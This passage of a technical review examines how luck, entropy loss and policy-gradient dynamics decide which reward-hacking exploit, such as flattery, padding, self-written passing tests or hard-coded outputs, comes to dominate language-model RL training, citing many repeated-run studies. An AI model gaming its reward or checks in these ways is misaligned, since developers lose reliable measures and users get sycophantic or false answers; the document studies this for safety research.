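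For example, suppose two actions each have a probability of 50%, the worse one has a reward of 0.5, and the learning rate is 2. If the policy picks the worse action first, its probability rises to 88%. A second pick raises it to 96%, and a third to 98.5%. Continuing this sequence indefinitely and multiplying the probabilities of all the picks gives about a 41% chance that the policy picks the worse action forever. The better action's reward doesn't affect this figure, because the policy never receives it.

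With the ordinary softmax gradient, the policy becomes certain more slowly. A pick adds only $\eta r(1-p)$ to the chosen action's logit, so the updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The probability of picking anything else then falls roughly as $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the better action is certain to be picked again eventually, though this may take a very long time.

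Mei and colleagues introduced the committal rate to measure this difference. It describes how quickly the probability of all other actions shrinks if the policy keeps sampling the same one. They prove that an algorithm that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, can be certain of reaching the best action only if it converges no faster than $1/t$.

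A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), shows that subtracting a baseline, the policy's mean reward, from each reward can repair the natural gradient. When the policy picks the worse of two actions almost every time, the mean is slightly above that action's reward, so each further pick lowers its probability a little instead of raising it. The paper proves that the best action's probability never vanishes and that the policy converges to it with probability 1. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce the variance of the updates, but here the variance is unbounded with or without one.

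GRPO also subtracts a baseline, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof requires the policy's exact mean reward and a learning rate that shrinks in a particular way, whereas GRPO uses the mean reward of one sampled group. If all sixteen rollouts use A and earn the same reward, the baseline equals that reward, so the policy moves neither further towards A nor back towards B. With the exact baseline, it would move back towards B.

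### From a table to a language model

In a tabular policy, every response has its own logit. A language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts. The same feedback probably occurs in language models, since common responses still contribute more updates than rare ones, but the guarantees of eventual convergence no longer apply.

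Shared weights can spread an early lead. A policy that has learned to praise one user's investment plan will probably praise the next user's business plan, so luck on a few prompts can affect all the others. But shared weights can also overturn a lead. Padding may earn extra reward on almost any prompt, while praise works mainly where the user has a stake in the answer. Padding could get more reinforcement in total even if it started out rarer on each prompt. Similarly, in a toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*, reasoning about the reward itself can dominate after training, however rare it is at the start, if the training environments are diverse enough.

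A language model can also use different strategies for different problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can route each problem to a strategy that was present in the pretraining data. By analogy, RLHF could realistically produce the hypothetical policy that flatters on questions of opinion and pads its answers to questions of fact.

The starting rates of exploits seem to depend little on chance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined base models choosing between a key, which had just failed, and a hammer. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, a model gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have given it 21% and 57%. If base models reproduce the frequencies in their training data this closely, the starting rates of exploits probably also reflect the data, and chance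 mostly enters when reinforcement learning samples from the models.

The table can also understate how rare the losing exploit becomes. In the previous section's calculation for two equally rewarded exploits, the odds of A to B rose to 2,700:1, but B still made up about 0.04% of responses, up from 0.01% at the start. The calculation treated all zero-reward responses as a single entry, and training lowered that entry's logit substantially. In a language model, those responses are spread over an enormous number of texts, each too rare for its own logit to move much. When the calculation accounts for this, B falls to about one response in a million by the time zero-reward responses are down to 1%. With a batch of 1,024 rollouts per step, B would then appear about once every 900 steps.

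### Strategy collapse in reasoning models

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) adds shared weights to the theory. It studies RLVR, mainly on mathematics, and its strategies are ways of solving a problem rather than exploits.

They define a strategy by how training affects it. For each response $i$ to a question, let $U_i$ be the gradient of its log probability with respect to the model's weights. An update on response $j$ with advantage $A_j$ changes the log probability of response $i$ by approximately

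$$\Delta\log\pi(i)\approx\eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j$$

The product $U_i^{\top}U_j$ measures the coupling between responses $i$ and $j$. If it is positive, reinforcing one also reinforces the other. Two responses are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other responses examined. They belong to the same strategy if they are neighbours and also have the same set of neighbours, which ensures that strategies don't overlap.

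Huang and colleagues tested whether this matches what a person would call a method by having another language model label the methods in correct solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pairs of solutions with the same method had much stronger positive coupling than pairs with different methods, which had weak or negative coupling. The same test would be worth running on exploits, because if praise and padding have positive coupling, reinforcing one would increase the other, and it would make less sense to count them as separate exploits.

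#### The concentration theorem

Their first theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. After an initial period, a single strategy holds nearly all the probability for a given question, with high probability over the randomness of training. The main assumptions are:

- The training and test questions are large samples from the same distribution.
- Test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1.
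- The policy that generates the rollouts is never more than one step old.
- The inverse of the learning rate is much larger than the number of tokens in a response and much smaller than that number cubed.

A learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens satisfy the last assumption. The theorem then implies that concentration occurs well before step 1,000, within the length of an ordinary run. The theorem doesn't identify which strategy wins, and because it applies to each question separately, it is compatible with the routing in *Select and Improve*. It is harder to reconcile with *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning*, which measured rising diversity in strategic phrases during training, although varied phrasing may not mean varied strategies in this technical sense.

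A second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs to reach a given accuracy. It assumes that different questions mostly have different answers and that every strategy starts with a reasonable share of the probability. The minimum is proportional to the number of questions raised to a power close to the accuracy, so higher accuracy requires more strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that training keeps removing strategies until too few remain, and accuracy then drops abruptly. They observed such drops in Qwen and Phi models. Their direct test of the second theorem is weaker evidence because they deliberately set the minimum low. All the tested models, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, had more strategies than that minimum.

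The predicted drop in accuracy probably wouldn't occur with exploits. Solving different problems takes different methods, but a test that always passes works on every programming problem. A run could settle on that exploit alone and keep a high, stable reward, so no sudden failure would alert the developers.

#### Fixed penalties and a warning index

The third theorem covers two fixed penalties for moving away from the reference policy: the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. With either penalty, if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on the best strategy.

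For KL, this follows from the odds formula in the previous section. The result shows that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration in every case, but it explains little about early chance because it applies only when there is a reward gap. In the experiments, GRPO runs with KL and JS penalties also collapsed.

Tracking strategies directly during training would be too expensive, so Huang and colleagues propose a warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each of the $G$ responses in a group, take the gradient $v_i$ of its log probability with respect to the model's output logits. Then

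$$\mathrm{MEI}=\frac{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and $G$ if they are identical. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal, based on measurements of two models before reinforcement learning.

This alarm is very sensitive. With 16 responses and gradients of equal size, the index reaches 1.013 when the average cosine similarity between two gradients is only about 0.001. In the GRPO example, the index crossed the threshold early in training, then surged much later, just before accuracy collapsed. The early crossing therefore gives plenty of warning but can't be used to predict when the collapse will come.

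#### Mesh Learning

In their remedy, Mesh Learning, a second language model writes several short prefixes for each question before training. Each prefix suggests a different method without doing any of the calculations. The policy generates a separate group of rollouts for each prefix, so it samples every suggested method during training, including any it would not have found unaided. A regularisation term balances learning progress across the methods so that none of them dominates the updates. After training, the policy has to suggest its own method.

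Huang and colleagues compared Mesh Learning with standard methods on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions and programming. Mesh Learning consistently did better, by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. On AIME26, a set of competition mathematics problems, every baseline eventually collapsed while Mesh Learning remained stable. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, every strategy keeps a nonzero probability. On its own, this guarantee is as weak as the one Juneja and colleagues give for their generator.

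A developer could use the same idea to search for reward flaws by writing prefixes that suggest praise, padding or false confidence. That would remove the luck of first sampling each exploit. However, it would only work for exploits that the developer had already thought of, or that a model included when writing the prefixes.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can make a behaviour more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next.

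Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in a response, such as 1 if it contains an emoji and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the policy's average. Let $\omega$ be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, and the new trait level is the old policy's average of $\omega s$. The change is therefore

$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

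The full equation has a second term for traits whose scores change when the weights change, such as a feature of the model's internal activations. That term is zero for traits visible in the text.

Suppose 10% of replies praise the user, and 60% of those contain an emoji, compared with 20% of other replies. Emoji then appear in 24% of all replies. If an update doubles the share of praising replies to 20%, the share with emoji rises to 28% even if emoji don't affect the reward, and an observer might mistake them for a second exploit.

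Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. The reward depended on a hidden quality, and they varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If no response in the table had the trait, it couldn't change.

They then trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts contained a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change. But hint-following is better understood as a shortcut that the reward reinforced directly than as a pure case of an unrewarded trait, because copying a hint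 that is right half the time earns reward half the time.

Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated policy, so the equation can break down a change that has already happened but can't predict which exploit will win. In a language model, an update can't select an exploit that is absent from the rollouts, but it can still change that exploit's probability through the shared weights, for example if the exploit has positive coupling with one that did appear.

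*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a project of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They want such measurements to give researchers a shared way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. If a run has settled into flattery, these measurements could help show whether the reward model rewards flattery directly or favours something else that correlates with it.

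### Training on random rewards

If rewards are random, decided by a coin toss, every response has the same expected reward, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from chance, the update rule or the model itself. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to train OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems.

In one experiment, researchers trained a checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy in 16 separate runs, using random rewards and responses from a slightly earlier checkpoint. After 500 updates, the average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but the best run reached 80% accuracy. The other fifteen runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Because the rewards contained no information about correctness, they can't explain why one run improved so much.

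The starting model and the prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues trained the earlier checkpoint on the same responses with the same random rewards, its accuracy began at 2.5% and never finished above 9.5%. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random updates seem to have brought out an ability that the model already had and that the instruction evoked.

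Researchers disagree about how much the update rule contributes. Shao and colleagues (discussed by Mao and colleagues) suspect that GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a probability, favours responses that are already common. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping doesn't explain the gains. If Shao and colleagues are right, some of what looks like chance is a bias towards whatever the model did most often at the start.

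These experiments measured accuracy, not exploits, but the method would make a useful control for RLHF. A researcher could take a run that ended in flattery and repeat it several times with random scores in place of the reward model's. If flattery took over in some of those runs too, its rise in the original run would be only weak evidence that the reward model gives flattery higher scores.

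## What falling entropy does to the alternatives

Once one exploit is ahead, a run can switch to another only if the policy still samples the other one occasionally. Researchers rarely count these samples, but they do log token entropy, which falls steeply in most runs without measures to prevent it. Whether this fall means the policy has stopped sampling the other exploits depends on why entropy falls and which choices become less varied.

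### Why policy-gradient updates lower entropy

Take one position in a response, where the policy gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$. Raising that token's logit slightly changes the entropy $H$ at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=-p_i\,(\log p_i+H)$$

The average of $\log p_i$ under the policy is $-H$, so the bracket is positive for tokens that are more common than average in this sense and negative for rarer ones. Raising a common token's logit therefore lowers the entropy, and raising a rare token's logit increases it. An update moves every logit at once, by $\Delta z_i$. Adding up the effects gives

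$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i+H)\,\Delta z_i=-\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i)$$

This is the covariance formula of Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. An ordinary policy-gradient step moves each logit by $\eta\,p_iA_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_i$ the advantage, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) substitutes this to get

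$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_i,\ p_iA_i)$$

*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the version for the natural policy gradient, which doesn't have the factor $p_i$ in front of the advantage. With or without that factor, entropy falls if the advantages favour tokens that are already common.

Suppose the policy chooses among three tokens, X, Y and Z, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The entropy is 0.802 nats. The table shows one exact update with a learning rate of 1, which is far too high for real training but makes the changes easy to see. Rewarded tokens get 1 and the others get 0.

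| What pays | X, Y and Z after the update | Change in entropy, by the formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | 76.4%, 15.4%, 8.2% | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| Only Z | 68.1%, 20.5%, 11.4% | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| X and Y equally | 71.8%, 19.5%, 8.7% | −0.032 | −0.032 |

When a second exploit earns the same reward as an established one, it still becomes less likely relative to the established one, for the reason derived in the previous section. But entropy rises when a rare exploit is the only one that earns reward, so the policy gradient does not force entropy down at every step. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, says that online policy gradients cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus, but that is true only while the covariance stays positive.

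Cui and colleagues found that during training on mathematics the covariance started high and gradually shrank, but stayed mostly positive. They attribute this to the base model already being well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a high probability are more often correct. Rewarding correct answers then mostly rewards tokens that were already likely.

An exploit starts out rare. The always-passing test in Ward and colleagues' experiment began at 2% of rollouts, so the policy presumably gave the rewarded choice a low probability at the token where it first departs from an honest solution. Under the formula, entropy at this token should rise as the exploit spreads and fall only after it has become common.

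The simple formula also assumes that each token has its own logit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version that includes how an update on one token changes the probability of another. This version reduces to a relation between probability and advantage only if those cross-effects vanish, which they don't in a language model with shared weights. But Cui and colleagues report that the simple formula closely matched the measured changes in entropy, so the cross-effects may not matter much for the average.

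### The early loss and the fitted curve

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

They then fitted a curve linking entropy to performance $R$ on held-out problems:

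$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, at zero entropy, so a developer could in principle estimate a run's final performance from its first few hundred steps. When $H$ is small, $e^H$ is close to $1+H$ and the curve is almost a straight line, which is consistent with the two percentages being nearly the same at both checkpoints.

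Performance can improve without a fall in entropy, although Cui and colleagues' description of the policy as trading entropy for performance is a fair summary of runs where nobody intervenes. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting value, and accuracy still rose. The run finished at 34.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, against 31.4% for plain GRPO. Across five mathematics benchmarks the difference was under half a point, so the extra entropy did no harm but helped little. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to work in which researchers deliberately minimised entropy and performance improved, and it treats the causal link between entropy and performance as an open question.

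The curve is also hard to apply to RLHF because Cui and colleagues chose checkable tasks "to avoid reward hacking", so $R$ measures real performance. In a run where the policy has learned an exploit, the training reward could keep rising as entropy falls while performance gets worse, and the fitted curve doesn't cover that case.

### What makes entropy fall faster

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many variants of GRPO. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

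| Training | Final token entropy | Average accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit loosened | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit loosened | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
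| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The sign of the advantage affected entropy the most. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the probability of unsampled tokens. Common tokens are sampled most often, so they gain the most. A negative advantage does the reverse. Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages produced the lowest entropy of any variant, and training only on tokens with negative advantages produced the highest.

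Clipping matters because GRPO often makes several updates on the same batch. After the first update the data are slightly out of date, or off-policy, so the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the update is pushing, the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. If an exploit depends on one token with a starting probability of 0.1%, and that probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it would take about 35 batches to reach 50%. With the upper limit at 1.28, the value Jin and colleagues tried, it would take about 26. These figures are rough because clipping stops the gradient instead of fixing the probability, but they show how it can slow the growth of an exploit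 that is still rare.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, checked this by estimating how each clipped token would have changed entropy. Tokens that hit the upper limit would mostly have raised it, and those that hit the lower limit would mostly have lowered it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* supports the conclusion in its title partly with a theoretical analysis of a toy setting.

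Petrenko and colleagues attribute GRPO's greater entropy loss, compared with RLOO, to its repeated updates on each batch. RLOO in its standard form updates only once on each fresh batch. Reusing a batch changes the policy more in total, which amplifies the covariance's effect on entropy. Clipping limits the loss. By their theorem, limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep the entropy after an update above 80% of its previous value, but losing 20% on each of ten batches would still remove 89% of it. RLOO also loses entropy when the base model is well calibrated to the reward, because the covariance is then positive.

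They also found a cause in common training software, which rounds log probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16 before calculating the ratio. On average, the rounding makes the ratio look too large, so tokens whose probability is rising hit the upper limit early and tokens whose probability is falling hit the lower limit late. Both errors reduce entropy. Two runs of the same recipe could therefore collapse at different speeds because of a setting in a software library.

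Researchers disagree about how much reusing data affects entropy. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with eight updates per batch and with one, and entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both, mostly within 50 steps. Jin and colleagues used the same base model and training problems, but found that much more entropy remained with one update per batch than with four. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Xu and colleagues gave the single-update run almost three times the learning rate. Another is that Jin and colleagues' four-update runs updated the model more often overall.

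Narrow data also sped up the fall in entropy. When Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems, or on problems chosen to be similar to one another, final entropy was generally lower. Yet about 600 problems were enough to match the accuracy from 17,000. An RLHF run on a narrow set of prompts might lose variety faster even though its average reward looks equally good.

### From low entropy to lost exploits

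The last column of that table is the best evidence that a policy loses alternatives when its entropy is low. The run without negative advantages and the run without positive ones ended at almost the same average accuracy, but within 64 attempts the low-entropy policy from the first run solved 67.7% of problems and the high-entropy policy from the second solved 73.5%. The low-entropy policy also did slightly worse than the base model by this measure, probably because it had lost some correct solutions that the base model could still produce occasionally.

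Jin and colleagues also found that the diversity of responses tracked entropy closely during training. Entropy was less closely linked to success within 64 attempts. The rank correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.59 on the five mathematics benchmarks and were negative on the programming and instruction-following tests, at −0.19 and −0.32. On those two tests, the high-entropy run without positive advantages solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than the low-entropy run. Some of the added randomness seems to have produced bad answers instead of new good ones.

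Sixty-four attempts are also too few to reliably detect rare responses. A response with a 1% chance per attempt has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts, and one with a 0.1% chance per attempt has only a 6% chance. Exploits often start at around these rates.

A small change in token probabilities can greatly change how often an exploit appears if it depends on many choices. Suppose a padded reply requires the policy to continue instead of stopping at ten separate points, with a 50% chance each time. The policy pads about one reply in 1,000. If training lowers each chance to 40%, it pads about one in 9,500. With 256 rollouts per step, padding then appears about once every 37 steps instead of once every four. But entropy at each of the ten points falls only from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. Averaged over a 500-token response, the drop is 0.0004 nats per token, too small to notice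 in a training log.

A large fall in logged entropy can be harmless in the same way. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. If entropy in a similar run fell from 0.20 to 0.07 nats per token, the total for a 500-token response would drop from 100 nats to 35. Choosing evenly among four exploits accounts for only 1.39 nats, so the policy could still use all four, but all 35 nats could equally come from different wordings of one.

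The effect of losing entropy depends on where in a response it is lost. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was consistently higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that rare solutions coincided with higher entropy during training. If the choice between two exploits also depends on a few such tokens, a log of entropy at those tokens would be far more informative than the average over all tokens. A researcher would first have to identify them, for example by finding where responses that use different exploits diverge.

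Another approach measures entropy over categories of whole actions instead of tokens. *ENVS* does this for its interface agents by sampling eight actions in each of 54 situations and grouping them by type and approximate screen position. This is much closer to entropy over exploits. But eight samples would miss an action that the agent takes 1% of the time in about 92% of cases, so the method shows what the agent usually does better than what it could still find.

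### Does entropy fall before the takeover or because of it?

If entropy falls first, a policy may stop sampling some exploits before any of them has spread, and preventing the fall could change which one it settles into. If entropy falls because one exploit has already taken over, raising it afterwards may only vary the wording of that exploit.

For the token where the policy chooses between exploits, the three-token example mostly supports the second order of events. While the rewarded token was rare, the other rare token rose slightly, from 20.0% to 20.5%, because the common token lost probability. Rare alternatives started to lose probability only when the rewarded token was the common one. An exploit that spreads from a low base should therefore take probability from honest responses first and from rival exploits later.

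The hypothetical policy from the start of the report went from flattering 3% of the time to 97%. Its entropy over the choice between flattering and not flattering is 0.135 nats at 3%, peaks at 0.693 when half of all replies flatter, and returns to 0.135 at 97%. A log of only the first and last steps would therefore show no change in this entropy.

The rest of the response can change differently. A reward model also rewards things the developers want, such as correct formatting and relevant answers, which the policy can usually produce already. Rewarding them lowers entropy early, and some of that drop could make a rare exploit rarer before the policy has ever sampled it, as in the padding example. So within one run, entropy can fall either before or after the policy finds an exploit.

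The published timings don't show which cause was responsible. Entropy was almost gone by step 50 in the runs of Xu and colleagues, and the claim of authority took hold by step 50 or 60 in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. But the models and set-ups were different, so the similar timing may be a coincidence. For the stuck run, it would help to know how many empty explanations there were at each step before the claim of authority spread. If the number was already falling by then, entropy loss or bad luck had removed the better exploit early. If it fell only afterwards, the takeover was the more likely cause.

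Petrenko and colleagues found some indirect evidence that early entropy matters more than late entropy. Checkpoints with more total entropy over training had higher test accuracy, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. We would expect both results if a policy has to find an alternative early enough to learn it. However, the evidence is correlational and concerns correct solutions rather than reward model exploits.

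### Learned reward models and the mode-collapse dispute

Researchers were asking whether RLHF in particular reduces variety before most of these measurements were made. In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that the base model answered in many ways, and it blamed RLHF. Janus corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF, but had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model responses that people had rated highly.

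The correction removed the main evidence against RLHF, but it didn't rule out that RLHF reduces variety. Fine-tuning a model on its own best-rated responses resembles reinforcement learning that uses only positive advantages, the variant with the lowest entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments. A model could therefore lose variety in much the same way under this kind of fine-tuning and under RLHF.

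The same post included a second-hand story from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model that the team had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its text ended up describing a wedding party. Positive sentiment can take many forms, but this policy had apparently settled into one. Without logs or repeated runs, there is no way to tell whether wedding parties scored highest or just became more likely early in training.

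Few measurements so far use learned reward models. In their chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues found almost no loss of distinct answers under GRPO. Abahana recorded both diversity and the learned reward in a series of small RLHF runs, with policies about the size of GPT-2. He compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), the traditional RLHF algorithm, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs without sampling during training.

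For each of 64 prompts, Abahana compared the responses of successive checkpoints and counted a comparison as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while a judge's score fell. In the most aggressive PPO setting, which had no KL penalty, this happened in 37 of 256 comparisons, or 14.5%. It never happened in 512 comparisons from DPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. However, neither score changed measurably in 418 of those 512, so these models may have avoided hacking largely because they hardly changed. Hacking also didn't decrease steadily as the KL penalty increased. The rate was below 1% at penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.01, but 9.4% at 0.03.

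In one example of such a hack, an earlier checkpoint answered a question about tax software by naming H&R Block and TurboTax. A later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which don't appear to be real tax products. The reward model's score went up, but one judge's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10 and the other's from 7 to 4.

Abahana measured diversity as the share of different words in a response and the share of different word pairs. The study doesn't report how these measures changed over training but uses them, with other features, to predict which responses would show hacking at the next checkpoint. The model was moderately accurate. Given one response that later showed hacking and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time. A larger share of different words predicted more later hacking (a standardised coefficient of 0.447), but a larger share of different word pairs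 predicted less (−0.285). Repetition of three-word phrases also predicted less hacking.

If lost variety reliably preceded hacking, both word measures should have had negative coefficients and repetition a positive one, but only the coefficient for word pairs had the expected sign. Abahana warns against reading the coefficients causally because the features overlap. The test responses also came from the same prompts and runs as the training ones. More fundamentally, these measures describe variety within one response. A policy could give every user the same elaborate compliment and still score well on both word measures, so the study can't establish whether PPO narrowed the range of exploits.

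Entropy may keep falling longer with a reward model than with a checker. Under GRPO, a group in which every rollout passes a test provides no learning signal, but a reward model gives even similar flattering responses slightly different scores, which GRPO scales up to full-sized advantages. If the better-scoring phrases are also the more common ones, the policy will keep narrowing its wording long after the exploit dominates its rollouts. The pressure on entropy is roughly zero on average if the scores are unrelated to how common a phrase is.

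### Counting the exploits that remain

Nearly all of this work measures entropy, accuracy or variety of wording, and hardly any of it identifies which exploits a policy could still reach, although Lyu and colleagues came close. The obvious method is to take checkpoints throughout a run, sample many responses from each and sort them by exploit. Rare exploits make this difficult, because a researcher needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that the policy uses once in 10,000 responses.

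Researchers can track exploits they already know about with less compute, because a language model can calculate the probability of a given text without generating it. A researcher could save a few dozen examples of each exploit before training and have each checkpoint compute their probabilities. This would show whether padding was becoming less likely even when no padded reply appeared in the rollouts. However, this method tracks particular wordings. A policy that has changed its style may give the saved examples a very low probability and still pad its replies in new words, so the researcher would also need to draw a large sample occasionally as a check.

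## What repeated runs and production runs show

A few groups have repeated runs often enough to measure how luck affects the timing of reward hacking. It is much harder to tell whether luck also affects which exploit a run settles into, because most of these experiments contain a single loophole or count all hacks together.

### How much luck affects the timing

The largest set of repeated runs comes from Deng and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check. The weaker check was the loophole, and it took two forms:

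- In 305 runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the code, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and passing that version earned full reward.
- In the other 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and passing those was enough. The model could write code that simply returned the expected outputs.

The initial hacking rate didn't determine the onset, the step at which half of the rollouts hack. Some starting policies hacked more often than others before training but took longer to reach that threshold. With the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the problem order or the number of rollouts per prompt also shifted the onset.

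Chance also affected the onset. Deng and colleagues ran the larger model with ten seeds for each of eight training recipes. A recipe fixes the problems and their order, so runs of the same recipe differ mainly in the rollouts they sample. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, and the groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average.

For one recipe the difference was exactly zero, probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold. The onset for such runs is recorded as the last training step. Without that recipe, the average difference rises to about 27%. If onset times roughly follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation across single runs of about 45% of the typical onset. With a typical onset at step 100, about a third of runs would reach the threshold before step 55 or after step 145.

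Comparing two recipes with one run of each could therefore easily put them in the wrong order. Even medians from two separate sets of five runs per recipe ranked the eight recipes only moderately alike, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

#### A simulator that samples behaviours

SimHack simulates these runs using little compute. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it draws a random batch of behaviours, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities using fitted coefficients. A hack on one problem can also change the probability of hacking on others.

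Deng and colleagues fitted the coefficients to ten runs of the small model and then predicted the median onset for the eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation was 0.85. The simulator did better than five real runs of the recipe itself, mostly because five runs give a noisy estimate. Some of the remaining error may also be noise, since the target was the median of only five real runs.

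Simulated runs of one recipe start from the same probabilities and go through the same problems, so only the random draws can make them differ. Their onsets varied about as much as those of real runs, which suggests that luck in sampling can account for much of the variation in timing. But the evidence on the spread is weaker than on the median. The simulator was only slightly better than five real runs at predicting when the earliest fifth of runs would reach the threshold, with an error score of 7.9% against 8.3%.

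Hacking tended to begin earlier in runs with more rollouts per prompt, as expected if more samples make a rare exploit more likely to appear. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps. If a run with 64 rollouts per prompt reaches the threshold in half as many steps as a run with 16, it has generated twice as many responses. A developer with a fixed compute budget might therefore not see hacking any earlier.

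The order of the problems also mattered. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to cause early hacking. They suggest that hard problems then pile up late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. In a run with several loopholes, the order could also affect which exploit gets ahead if different problems make different exploits easier.

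#### A rare behaviour that won

Each environment has one loophole, but two ways of passing still competed in the runs with visible example tests. Among the responses that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate training.

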